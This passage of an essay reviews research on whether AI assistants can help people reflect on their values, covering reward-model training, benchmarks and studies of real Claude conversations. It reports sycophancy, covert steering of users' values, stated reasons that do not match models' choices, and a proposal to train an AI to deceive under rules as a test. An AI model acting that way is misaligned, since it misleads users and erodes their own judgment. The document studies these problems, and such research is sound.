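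The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders, which made 56 comparisons for each set of eight. Its instructions listed 15 standards for a good argument, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument answers likely objections. Another was whether it persuades its audience. If the model's choice depended on which answer came first, the researchers counted a tie. From the results they estimated a strength *s* for each answer, using this formula for the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j*:

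P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν · exp(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If it were 2, for example, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. To discourage padding, the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

rᵢ = sᵢ − 0.3 · zᵢ

Here *z* is how many standard deviations longer an answer is than the average for its set. Training reinforced an answer to the extent that its reward *r* exceeded the average reward of the other seven answers in the set. It adjusted only the visible answers, not the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. The calculation does not refer to a correct verdict or to a person who needed help.

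The model judged arguments reasonably well at the start. It was shown pairs of arguments that people had already rated, with each pair presented in both orders. Where it gave the same verdict both times, it agreed with people in 78.5 percent of cases. Agreement rose to 93.3 percent where people's preference was strongest, and fell to little better than chance where they were nearly evenly split.

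Training made the model more decisive. It used *must* and *should* much more often and *because*, *though* and *even if* less often, largely regardless of which ethical theory it was arguing from. On 680 ambiguous moral choices from a separate test, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 percent of cases before training and 6.6 percent after. In replies to people seeking everyday advice, hedging fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent.

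Training did not improve the model's moral judgment. Given 1,391 everyday conflicts, each told first from one side and then from the other, it sided with both narrators in 45.3 percent of cases before training and 44.0 percent afterwards. It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5 percent of replies, up from 5.2 percent. On a test about fables, each with one accepted moral, its accuracy fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes its premises from the user's account because that is the easiest source, but they did not test this explanation.

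They repeated the training with invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and again with the preliminary reasoning included. Both versions became about as consistent as the first but were more sycophantic. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt, without any training, cut the rate at which it sided with both narrators to 26.8 percent, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of replies.

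It is sometimes reasonable for an assistant to accept a user's framing when the question is about that user's own values. But if the billionaire asks whether to disinherit a nephew after a quarrel, an assistant that accepts his account of the quarrel without question will not help him think about the decision. It is also a mistake to tell him confidently that he "must" do something when his values leave the choice open, although the trained model did recognise ambiguity slightly more often than before.

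The experiment used one small model and trained each version only once, and no human graded the trained model's arguments. The model always judged itself, and a larger or independent judge might have rewarded something better.

A rubric for help with values could reward balance instead of persuasiveness, but the grader would have to recognise balance. Two Gemma models checked the same replies by the untrained model for acceptance of the user's framing. The smaller one found it in 5.2 percent of replies and the larger one in 54.3 percent. They seem to have differed mainly in strictness, since the larger model also flagged nearly everything that the smaller one did. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o classify replies to people seeking advice, and found that it could reliably distinguish open approval from open disapproval, but not implied approval from neutrality. In a polite conversation about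 charity, most steering would be implied, so a model grader would be least reliable on the part of the skill where users most need help.

### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes building better graders in stages. Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they do philosophy, and developers would modify the systems to do better. If people can recognise philosophy that is somewhat better than their own, this should produce systems slightly more competent than most philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after. The plan depends on good work being easier to recognise than to produce. For instance, many people can tell that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy without being able to do it at his level.

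The graders would score the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. Developers could also train several different systems and trust the points on which they converge. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that, at some level, recognizing good reasoning might stop being easier than producing it. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might also be equally competent, in which case better grading would never settle their disagreement.

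Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires. The two also discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work above one's own level.

The Gemma experiment gives a further reason for doubt, because the model became less consistent as a judge of arguments as it became more consistent in answering moral questions. The share of pairs of human arguments on which it gave no stable verdict rose from 33.5 percent before training to 47.3 percent afterwards, although its stable verdicts agreed with people about as often as before. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues were not training it to judge human arguments, and anyone building a ladder would presumably train for that. But a system can get better at answering moral questions while getting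 worse at judging arguments, so each new generation would need a separate test as a grader.

Small biases could also pass from each round of grading to the next. If the first philosophers slightly overvalued tidy principles, the systems they graded would probably learn the same preference and reward it in their successors. Developers who compared several systems would not notice the bias, because all the systems would share it.

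Philosophers may be the wrong people to start with as graders of help with personal values. They can grade an argument about charity, but they have no special knowledge of how much weight a particular billionaire gives to his home town. Counsellors could grade how well an assistant listens and explains, and it is probably easier to recognise a perceptive question than to think of one. Steering may be harder to recognise, since the people in Cheng and colleagues' live chat experienced it for eight rounds without noticing.

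Convergence would also have to be interpreted differently. If several independent systems give the same account of one man's values, that is mild evidence that the account is accurate, but if they lead all their users to the same charity, they are probably no longer responding to each user's values.

The podcast also discussed the worry that selecting against moral conclusions that look "weird" to people could lock in something mediocre. Telling graders to ignore conclusions only partly solves this, because a bizarre conclusion can be good evidence of bad reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone who concludes that the Earth is flat.

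Suppose a billionaire thinks carefully for months and decides to spend his fortune on the welfare of wild fish. A grader who reads the transcripts might mark the assistant down for letting him reach that decision, and over many rounds of training, assistants would learn to guide people back to respectable causes. The grader could ask the billionaire whether he stands by his decision and make his answer part of the score.

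### The person's own later verdict

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was changing its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". An assistant could similarly ask the billionaire, a year after a gift, whether he still endorses it and whether their conversations helped him. Training on his answers would penalise some of the flattery that immediate ratings reward. For example, if an assistant convinces him that he owes his nephew no apology, he may be grateful at first but regret months later that he didn't apologise.

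Later endorsement is a slow signal. Many other things happen in a year, so developers would need many reports to learn which conversations had helped. They could never collect a report about a will that has taken effect, because the person who made it would be dead.

Steering is a more serious problem because it affects how people later judge their decision as well as the decision itself. Suppose one assistant leads a hundred undecided donors to malaria charities by barely mentioning anything else, while another explains the alternatives fully to a similar hundred. Suppose also that a year later, 95 donors in the first group are content with their choice, but only 80 in the second, because they know what they gave up. Training on later endorsement would favor the first assistant. Cheng and colleagues found something similar over a shorter period, when people gave better ratings to the model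 that made them surer of themselves. Waiting a year for the ratings would help only if something during that year made those people reconsider.

To detect value drift, developers could tell people how their views came about before asking for a rating. Participants in the live chat rated the model before learning that the researchers had assigned its stance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once sycophancy is visible, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Ratings given after such a disclosure would be more useful. In ordinary use, however, nobody may know that the assistant has a slant, in which case developers could not disclose it.

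A method from persuasion research could reveal some of these hidden slants. An assistant could talk to many donors, starting with figures for a random half and with personal ties for the rest. If 60 percent of those who heard figures first chose a charity abroad, against 40 percent of the others, the starting point would have changed the choice of at least about a fifth of the donors. Training could reward the assistant for shrinking that difference, for example by returning to both kinds of consideration before the donor decides. Developers would not need to know the right choice for any donor.

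The assistant could also get a perfect score by pushing every donor towards the same charity, whichever way it started, which would eliminate the difference but take away the donors' choice. The Gemma model similarly became more consistent about order without judging any better. Developers would therefore have to add other measures, such as informed endorsement a year later, or a check that donors who begin with different convictions still tend to reach different decisions.

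These measures do not require a finished theory of good philosophy, so the problem may be more tractable than Dai fears. But someone has to design them, pay for them and perhaps accept a model that users like less, and ordinary assistant training gives developers little reason to do so. A public failure can give them a reason. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. A slant that users enjoy and never notice would not create public pressure to make such changes.

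## Whether the skill grows with general ability

Assistants might get better at helping people reflect on their values as their general ability improves, even if developers never directly reward that help. Researchers can look for this by comparing large models with small ones, new models with old ones, and scores on moral tasks with scores in mathematics or programming. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 made such comparisons. They measured abilities close to the skill, such as matching typical moral verdicts or raising the considerations an expert would raise, and their results seem to conflict at first. Nearly all the models they tested came out in 2025 or earlier, so individual scores are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026, though patterns across many models should hold for longer.

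### Matching typical verdicts

The clearest evidence that size helps comes from dilemmas about self-driving cars. An online experiment called the Moral Machine collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas of the same kind. The models had between 270 million and a trillion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size.

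The dilemmas varied nine features, such as whether the potential victims were young or old, human or animal, and crossing the road legally or illegally. For each feature, Takemoto estimated how much it changed a model's choices when everything else stayed the same. For example, if a model spared a group 70 percent of the time when its members were young and 40 percent of the time when they were old, the effect of age would be 0.3. This gives nine effects for the model, *m*₁ to *m*₉, and nine for the human participants, *h*₁ to *h*₉. The distance between them is:

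D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Larger models came closer to the human average. The distance was roughly proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21 percent closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also did better, especially the smaller ones. Once Takemoto allowed for size, newer models did no better than older ones, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to show. Developers of the proprietary models do not publish their sizes, so Takemoto used outside estimates.

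A model can move closer to the average person while moving away from a particular one. Suppose that sparing humans over pets has an effect of 0.6 for people in general but only 0.2 for the billionaire, who loves his dogs. A small model with an effect of 0.3 is closer to him than a larger model with an effect of 0.55, even though the larger model is closer to the average. The participants also gave immediate verdicts, which may differ from those they would reach after reflection. Still, knowing what people typically think gives an assistant a reasonable first guess about a stranger, so the result supports part of the argument from prediction.

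The larger models also resembled each other more. Takemoto suggests that they may be converging on a shared moral outlook or may only be answering more consistently. A consistent model could still adapt to each user, but if large models share an outlook, people who consult several of them will hear much the same opinion each time.

Good instructions can make up for some of the difference in size. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested 12 open models from 2023 to early 2025 on four collections of moral scenarios. The models chose between two verdicts, and accuracy was how often their choices matched the labels in each collection. Asking a model to reason before it answered raised its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. A prompt that combined a psychological theory of basic human values with care ethics, which emphasises relationships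 and empathy, raised it by 3.7 points, and a prompt to reason from first principles raised it by 7.3.

The paper claims in one place that small models gained most from structured prompts and in another that large ones did. Averaging the accuracies it gives for each model suggests that the gains were nearly equal:

| Size of model | Models | Accuracy when asked only for a verdict | Accuracy when asked to reason from first principles | Gain |
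|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 billion parameters | 5 | 60.1 | 67.5 | 7.4 |
| 12 to 15 billion | 4 | 62.0 | 69.0 | 7.0 |
| 32 to 123 billion | 3 | 66.9 | 73.5 | 6.6 |

With the better prompt, the small models slightly outperformed large models asked only for a verdict. But the large models improved almost as much with the same prompt, so most of their lead remained. The results also show a gap between capability and disposition, since a model that does seven points better when told to reason from first principles already had some ability it was not using.

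First-principles reasoning did not always help. On the largest collection, it lowered one 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 75.4 to 73.2 percent. In one case that Chakraborty and colleagues examined closely, a model gave the expected verdict under the simple prompts but the wrong one under the structured prompts, because it applied abstract norms rigidly and neglected practical and personal considerations. An assistant might make the same mistake when helping a user reflect on their values. Even the expected verdict may not be right for a particular user. In the largest collection, GPT-4 produced the labels and people then checked them.

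The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the written reasoning of two much larger models, and its accuracy improved on all three collections they used. This shows that small models can learn to reason better about such cases, but only if someone deliberately trains them to.

### Giving good reasons

Someone working out what they value needs good considerations more than a verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) tests whether models supply them. For the test, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote down what good reasoning about each of 1,000 dilemmas should include or avoid, producing 23,018 criteria weighted by importance. In most of the dilemmas, the model advises someone, such as a person wondering whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. A separate model checked which criteria each answer met.

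The criteria do not seem to favour particular conclusions. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This makes the test more relevant to personal values than one with a single correct verdict.

The 14 models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. On average, their reasoning satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. The average was only 52.7 percent for identifying relevant considerations, 50.1 percent for clarifying the available actions and their implications, and 47.9 percent for weighing considerations against each other. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 32.3 percent on clarifying actions. It often planned to offer a balanced analysis and a nuanced compromise without working out what the person could do.

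General ability did not predict these scores. The researchers compared the scores with results from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer, and with tests of mathematics, programming and difficult academic questions. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The largest model did not score best in any of the five model families.

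These results are weaker evidence against the default view than they appear. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.7. The scores also came from the reasoning models write before they answer, and a model that spells out more steps has more chances to meet a criterion. After a correction for length, the largest model did best in four of the five families, although the correlations with other tests remained weak. For some proprietary models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. *MoReBench* therefore gives good evidence that capable models of 2025 left out a lot, but only moderate evidence that greater capability would not help.

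Another 150 dilemmas give evidence on whether a model can follow someone else's way of reasoning. Models had to reason according to a particular moral theory, and experts wrote separate criteria for each theory. Scores averaged 65.9 percent for Kantian ethics and 64.8 percent for utilitarianism, but 58.0 percent for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 percent for a theory that derives morality from self-interested bargaining. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 percent and the best model scored 74.7 percent. Suppose the billionaire asks what a good uncle and neighbour would do with his money. These results suggest that many models would follow his reasoning less well than if he were counting lives saved, even if he told them how he wanted to think.

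In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's moral explanations fit its choices. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through concern for social rules at stage 4, to abstract principles at stages 5 and 6. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. The models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Other models then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 answers.

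About 86 percent of the models' answers were at stage 5 or 6, compared with roughly 20 percent for people, about half of whom reason mainly at stage 4. Larger models tended to score a little higher, but every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00, including one with only 8 billion parameters, which averaged 5.17. Model size (small, medium or large) accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. Even the small models scored near the top of the scale, so the test had little room to show improvement with size. The dilemmas are also famous, so the models were probably trained on textbook discussions of them.

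Comparing the models' explanations with their choices was more informative. Most models' choices broadly fitted their explanations, but some medium-sized models appealed to high principles while choosing options the researchers associated with a lower stage of moral reasoning. The mismatch was smallest in two of the largest models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Their measure of the mismatch is open to question, because Kohlberg graded people's reasons, and people can give reasons from the same stage for opposite choices. But if some models' stated reasons do not explain their choices, a user cannot find out why those models chose as they did by examining the reasons they give.

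The models also reasoned in nearly the same style across all dilemmas and prompts. A man who thinks of his gift as a duty to his town may not want to discuss it as a question of universal justice. An assistant that always frames it that way might change how he thinks, however good its arguments are.

### Supporting the user's own decisions

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured how far assistants support *human agency*, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their own future deliberately. They tested 25 models, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the newest, on six kinds of behaviour. For each kind, one AI system wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another marked the models' replies against a list of faults. The table gives scores out of 100 for the four kinds closest to helping people with their personal values.

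| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2 | 62 to 81 for four of the newest models; under 10 for 12 older ones |
| Avoids manipulating values | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1 | Meta's models averaged 56.2 and Anthropic's 25.1 |
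| Defers important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2 | OpenAI's models ranged from 2.1 to 48.8 |
| Maintains social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0 | Claude 3.5 models scored about 89 to 94, and Claude 4 models 12 to 24 |

The increase in clarifying questions supports the default view, since an assistant must ask questions to draw out what someone thinks. However, this behaviour can be fragile. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 66.9, but its score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the message, even a request to act as a helpful assistant.

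The weakening of social boundaries is harder to reconcile with steady improvement. The Claude 4 models were generally more capable than their predecessors, and nothing suggests they had lost the ability to decline a relationship. Their disposition had changed, perhaps because Anthropic wanted it to. Some people would also call the newer behaviour an improvement, since adults can reasonably choose an AI companion. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary development, including current safety practices, "cannot be relied upon to increase agency support".

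Anthropic's models were the most supportive across the six behaviours taken together but the least supportive of unusual values. This suggests a model can improve at one part of helping people with their values without improving at the others.

The test of unusual values is the closest to the billionaire's problem. If he insisted on giving only to charities with palindromes for names, a supportive assistant would help him find them, while an unsupportive one would steer him towards charities that do more good. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values so that political controversy and safety rules would not affect the replies. The test therefore measures whether a model respects a value that someone already holds, not whether it can help someone who is unsure. A friend might also reasonably ask the billionaire whether he really cares most about palindromes.

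Each test used one message and one reply, both in English. The AI marker agreed moderately well with the average rating from 468 people, and better than those people agreed with one another. Its marks therefore seem usable, but the people's disagreement shows that the standard is unsettled.

### The evidence for each part of the skill

The studies conflict less once one separates the five parts of the skill, because each study measured something different.

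| Part of the skill | Closest evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out what the person thinks | Newer models ask many more clarifying questions (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Whether the questions help people discover values they have not put into words |
| Laying out options and implications | Models meet about half of experts' criteria, with no clear link to other abilities (*MoReBench*) | Whether the options suit a particular user |
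| Presenting without steering | Respect for unusual values differs between developers (Sturgeon and colleagues); models of all sizes reason in a similar, principled style (Kasat and colleagues) | Slants that build up over a long conversation |
| Predicting where reflection would lead | Larger models are closer to average human verdicts (Takemoto) | What one person would conclude after reflection |
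| Recognising when values leave the answer open | Willingness to leave decisions to the user varies widely, even within one company (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Whether a model can tell an open choice from one that the person's values settle |

A larger model could be better than a smaller one at guessing what most people would say, but no better at presenting the alternatives fairly. The argument that these skills improve by default as models become more capable is strongest for prediction and asking questions. It is weak for presenting options without steering, since getting better at predicting people could even make steering worse.

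### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. If this training makes models better at reasoning in general, it could also make them better at helping people reflect on their values.

Two of the studies offer some support. Takemoto found that models that reason at length were closer to human verdicts, and Kasat and colleagues found the smallest mismatch between explanations and choices in two large models of this type. Developers usually train such models on many problems with checkable answers. But the benefit may come from the extra thinking a model does about each dilemma rather than from that training. Some of Takemoto's tests compared the same model with extended reasoning switched on and off, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that ordinary models also improved when a prompt told them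 to reason.

The evidence that general ability does not easily transfer to this skill comes mainly from *MoReBench*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was known for excelling in mathematics and programming competitions, yet its reasoning met only 26.9 percent of the criteria about weighing moral considerations. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, it did not identify the risk that students who relied on the tutors might stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from another company, identified this risk. Part of Gemini's low score may reflect brief summaries of its reasoning, but missing a step like this is an error.

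Thornley has the impression that models are worse at formal philosophy than their mathematical skill would suggest, and a quick, informal trial fits this. One writer asked Claude in three separate sessions for a new impossibility proof in moral philosophy, meaning a proof that several plausible principles cannot all be true. The writer found one result mildly interesting but obvious, and the other two uninteresting. One of the uninteresting results was a special case of a theorem from 1970. A reader added that one proof introduced an assumption and never used it. The writer thought the hard part was choosing principles worth combining, since the mathematics in such proofs is usually simple.

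A proper test would measure how well a model helps people reflect on their values, train it only on mathematics and code, and then measure it again. None of these studies did this. The Google DeepMind experiment did compare a small model before and after training, but the training was on moral dilemmas. The model became more consistent, but its judgments did not improve.

A commenter on a post by Ben on the forum LessWrong suggests a reason for AI's uneven progress. AI systems need far more examples than people do, but they can practise on vast numbers of them quickly. They therefore become superhuman where feedback is plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, and lag behind in areas such as philosophy. If this is right, AI assistants could get better every year at helping people reflect on their values while their technical ability improves even faster.

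### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman expects general ability to carry over more than this. When asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast who would pay for AI that gives wise and honest advice, he replied that the underlying abilities are closely connected to those of any capable system. For instance, an AI that writes software has to predict whether its program will work and how often it will crash.

Shulman thinks long-term forecasting is more of a separate skill, because history provides few independent examples. The world has had only one global economy, so an AI cannot learn about recessions from millions of separate cases, as it can learn Go from millions of separate games. But individual lives provide many cases. Shulman mentions the romantic lives of 100 million people, which an AI could learn to forecast over long periods because what happens to each couple is largely independent of the others.

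Encouragingly, developers could in principle train a model to help people with their values by using many records of people who faced a hard choice and later described how they felt about it. The model would learn how people's values change, including changes caused by pressure, bad luck or a persuasive salesman. It would still need another way to identify the changes people would accept.

Shulman's plan for questions whose answers nobody can check starts with developers writing rules of good reasoning in ordinary language and training AI systems to follow them. Anthropic's *constitutional AI* already works this way, with a model judging which of two responses better follows a written rule. One rule might be to ask whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other side. Another might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data, a practice that has made published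 experiments easier to replicate.

Researchers would then test different sets of rules on questions with known answers and keep the set that did best. Shulman wants the set to be small and simple, because a long enough list of rules could contain the answers to the test. He would also train an AI to deceive people while appearing to follow the rules, and strengthen the rules until it could no longer succeed. As an intermediate step, researchers could see whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 would foresee quantum mechanics. Finally, AI would apply the rules to harder questions.

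Bentham's Bulldog describes a version with several superintelligent systems, each with its own approach to reasoning. One might rely more on intuitions about particular cases, and another on general principles. They could also differ in how much weight they give to simplicity over fitting the data. People would see which system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its answers about ethics.

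The plan would help the billionaire most with questions of fact that he mistakes for questions of value. Shulman points out that people used to defend barring women from professions by claiming that women did not want to enter them, which would have made the bar unnecessary. The billionaire may similarly believe he owes the hospital his money because it would close without him. An AI with a good forecasting record could tell him how likely that is, and his sense of obligation might change with the answer.

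Shulman's approach could also catch some kinds of steering. He observes that journalists can mislead readers with a series of true statements, and that researchers can measure this by asking the readers questions with known answers. They could test the valet's lessons the same way. If an hour of accurate statistics leaves the billionaire believing that the hospital treats half as many patients as it does, the lesson has misled him. A developer could penalise an assistant for leaving users with such false beliefs, without deciding where anyone should donate. This would not catch a lesson that conveys every fact correctly but makes the billionaire care less about his home town.

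The plan's weak point is that good values may depend on having the right starting intuitions. An AI that favours tidy principles over old convictions may well do best in science, where simple theories often predict new results more accurately. People following the plan would then trust it about the billionaire's values too, even though his values don't have to predict anything. And if two AIs reasoned identically about facts but differed in how much they thought people owe their home towns, they would get the same score on every checkable question, so no test of this kind could distinguish them.

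Bentham's Bulldog suggests that training might give a superintelligence more accurate intuitions. People often underestimate large problems because they cannot picture them, and an AI might avoid that mistake. With personal values, however, an apparent mistake of this kind may be a commitment, as with the billionaire's loyalty to his home town.

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes combining the views of the best-performing systems. If the systems agreed about what each charity achieves but disagreed about where the billionaire should give, this would suggest that the choice depends on intuitions that the tests had not settled. An assistant could then ask him about those intuitions.

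In a discussion of how to repair the plan, a reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that if checkable and uncheckable questions call for different kinds of reasoning, people should try to adjust for the difference and ask whether an AI's basic principles seem plausible in themselves. Someone replied that people could also test the AIs on uncheckable questions where they are confident of the right answer. The first reader thought this was an improvement, but pointed out that someone would still have to decide which answers count as right, which is a question of metaphilosophy.

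That difficulty is smaller when the AI is helping one person, because his own convictions can serve as the test. The billionaire could list 30 judgments he is sure of, for example that he should not break a promise to a nephew in order to give more to charity. Researchers could show an AI 20 of them and see which rules of reasoning best predict the other 10. This would reveal something about how he weighs principles against particular loyalties, and rules that did best at forecasting might do badly on it. But his firm judgments would be about promises and family, and the same weights might not apply to charity, where he has hardly any views yet.

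## What assistants do when people bring them questions of value

Most studies of general ability graded what models wrote in reply to invented messages, so they could not show whether anyone became clearer about what they valued. Researchers have approached that question by classifying many real conversations, and by running experiments that measure people's values or plans after they talk to an AI. Some have also built assistants specifically for reflection, which gives a little evidence about whether deliberate design helps.

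### Conversations with Claude

The two largest studies of real use are both about Claude. Anthropic staff carried out one and worked on the other with researchers from ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. Outsiders can't repeat either analysis because the conversations are private.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 308,210 of 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025, keeping those in which Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude models then listed the values each user had stated and classified how the assistant had responded. *Strong support* meant enthusiastically building on the user's values, and *strong resistance* meant promoting opposing values or refusing a request. *Reframing* meant acknowledging the user's concern but suggesting another way to see it. The last column of the table excludes conversations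 with no values to respond to.

| Claude's response | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those with user values to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

Claude supported the user's values about two thirds of the time, but probably few of these users were trying to work out what to value. The values they stated most often were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, and authenticity came up most in conversations about marketing copy, fiction and career materials. In such conversations, supporting a user's values can simply mean helping them write a clear cover letter.

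Huang and colleagues also counted only values that users stated outright, partly to protect users' privacy. If someone planning a family reunion said he wanted to strengthen family bonds, the classifier would record that, but not a concern for poorer relatives that he only hinted at by mentioning the cost of a resort. The study therefore can't show how well Claude draws out values that people have not put into words.

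Claude reframed requests unusually often in discussions of mental health and relationships, and it was unusually likely to bring up "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice. Many people would find this sensible, but a woman deciding how to look after her ageing father may think mainly in terms of duty, and an assistant that regularly mentions boundaries will steer her and others like her in the same direction. Claude also stated its values more openly when it resisted or reframed a request than when it supported one, so its values are least visible to users when a conversation is going smoothly.

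In about a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. To settle that, researchers would need to know whether the user would have kept the value after more thought.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for harm, in 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgments that are not authentically their own, or actions that don't fit their values. They argue that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering the user even if the aim is to help.

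The researchers usually couldn't observe anyone's authentic values, so they graded each conversation's potential to distort them. The grade for value judgments was "none" if Claude helped the user clarify their own values and offered several perspectives. It was "moderate" if the user regularly relied on Claude for verdicts, such as whether they were a good person, and "severe" if they systematically handed their moral judgment over to Claude. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a larger one graded the rest. In tests, more than 95 percent of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, so this is a loose standard and the counts are rough.

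Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's value judgments. The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential, about one in 190. The overall rate is low partly because people use Claude so much for programming. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

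In a typical serious case, someone described trouble with a partner and asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" Claude called the partner toxic or narcissistic and said what the user deserved or ought to do. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them. Claude helped them make a decision but didn't help them work out what they thought about love or acceptable treatment.

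Sharma and colleagues separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that a user had actually made a value judgment or taken an action that was not their own. But it stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. These results fit the experiments on sycophantic advice, in which people preferred the adviser who took their side. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked what they thought.

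The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, as models became more capable. It rose even within the most personal topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of rated conversations. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

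Conversation logs show very little about users' later reflection. In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no sign that a user had adopted an inauthentic value judgment, but they do not find this reassuring, because a user would have had to recognise the problem and tell Claude about it in the same conversation. A few users came back to say they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and some of them said "it wasn't me". But if a woman accepts Claude's opinion of her husband in December, the data will not show whether she has changed her mind by March or decided that the opinion was right.

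The grading also does not distinguish good help from the absence of harm, so a conversation in which Claude helped someone clarify their values would get the same grade as one about a recipe.

### Experiments on people's values and judgments

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether an assistant can help someone think without changing their priorities. They gave 200 adults in the United States three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time. In one, a man had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city he and his partner liked. Participants wrote advice for the person in each dilemma and then answered a questionnaire about their own values.

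The experiment used AI only in the second round. A quarter of the participants talked to GPT-5.4, a quarter to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a quarter to Gemini 3 Flash, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told all three models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or argue for particular values. Many people would want roughly this from an assistant that helps them reflect.

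The questionnaire measured four groups of values: openness to change (*O*), self-enhancement, such as achievement and power (*E*), conservation, such as security and tradition (*C*), and self-transcendence, such as caring for others (*T*). The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so that somebody who rated everything highly would not seem to have different priorities. They then calculated how far each person put personal concerns ahead of social ones:

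personal focus = (4·O + 3·E) / 7 − (C + T) / 2

A score of zero means equal weight on both. The weights 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions about each kind of personal value.

All the groups began on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three groups that had talked to a model moved to the personal side. Compared with people who read the fixed text, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, about a third to a half of a standard deviation. Most of the change came from self-enhancement. The differences had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants considered without AI.

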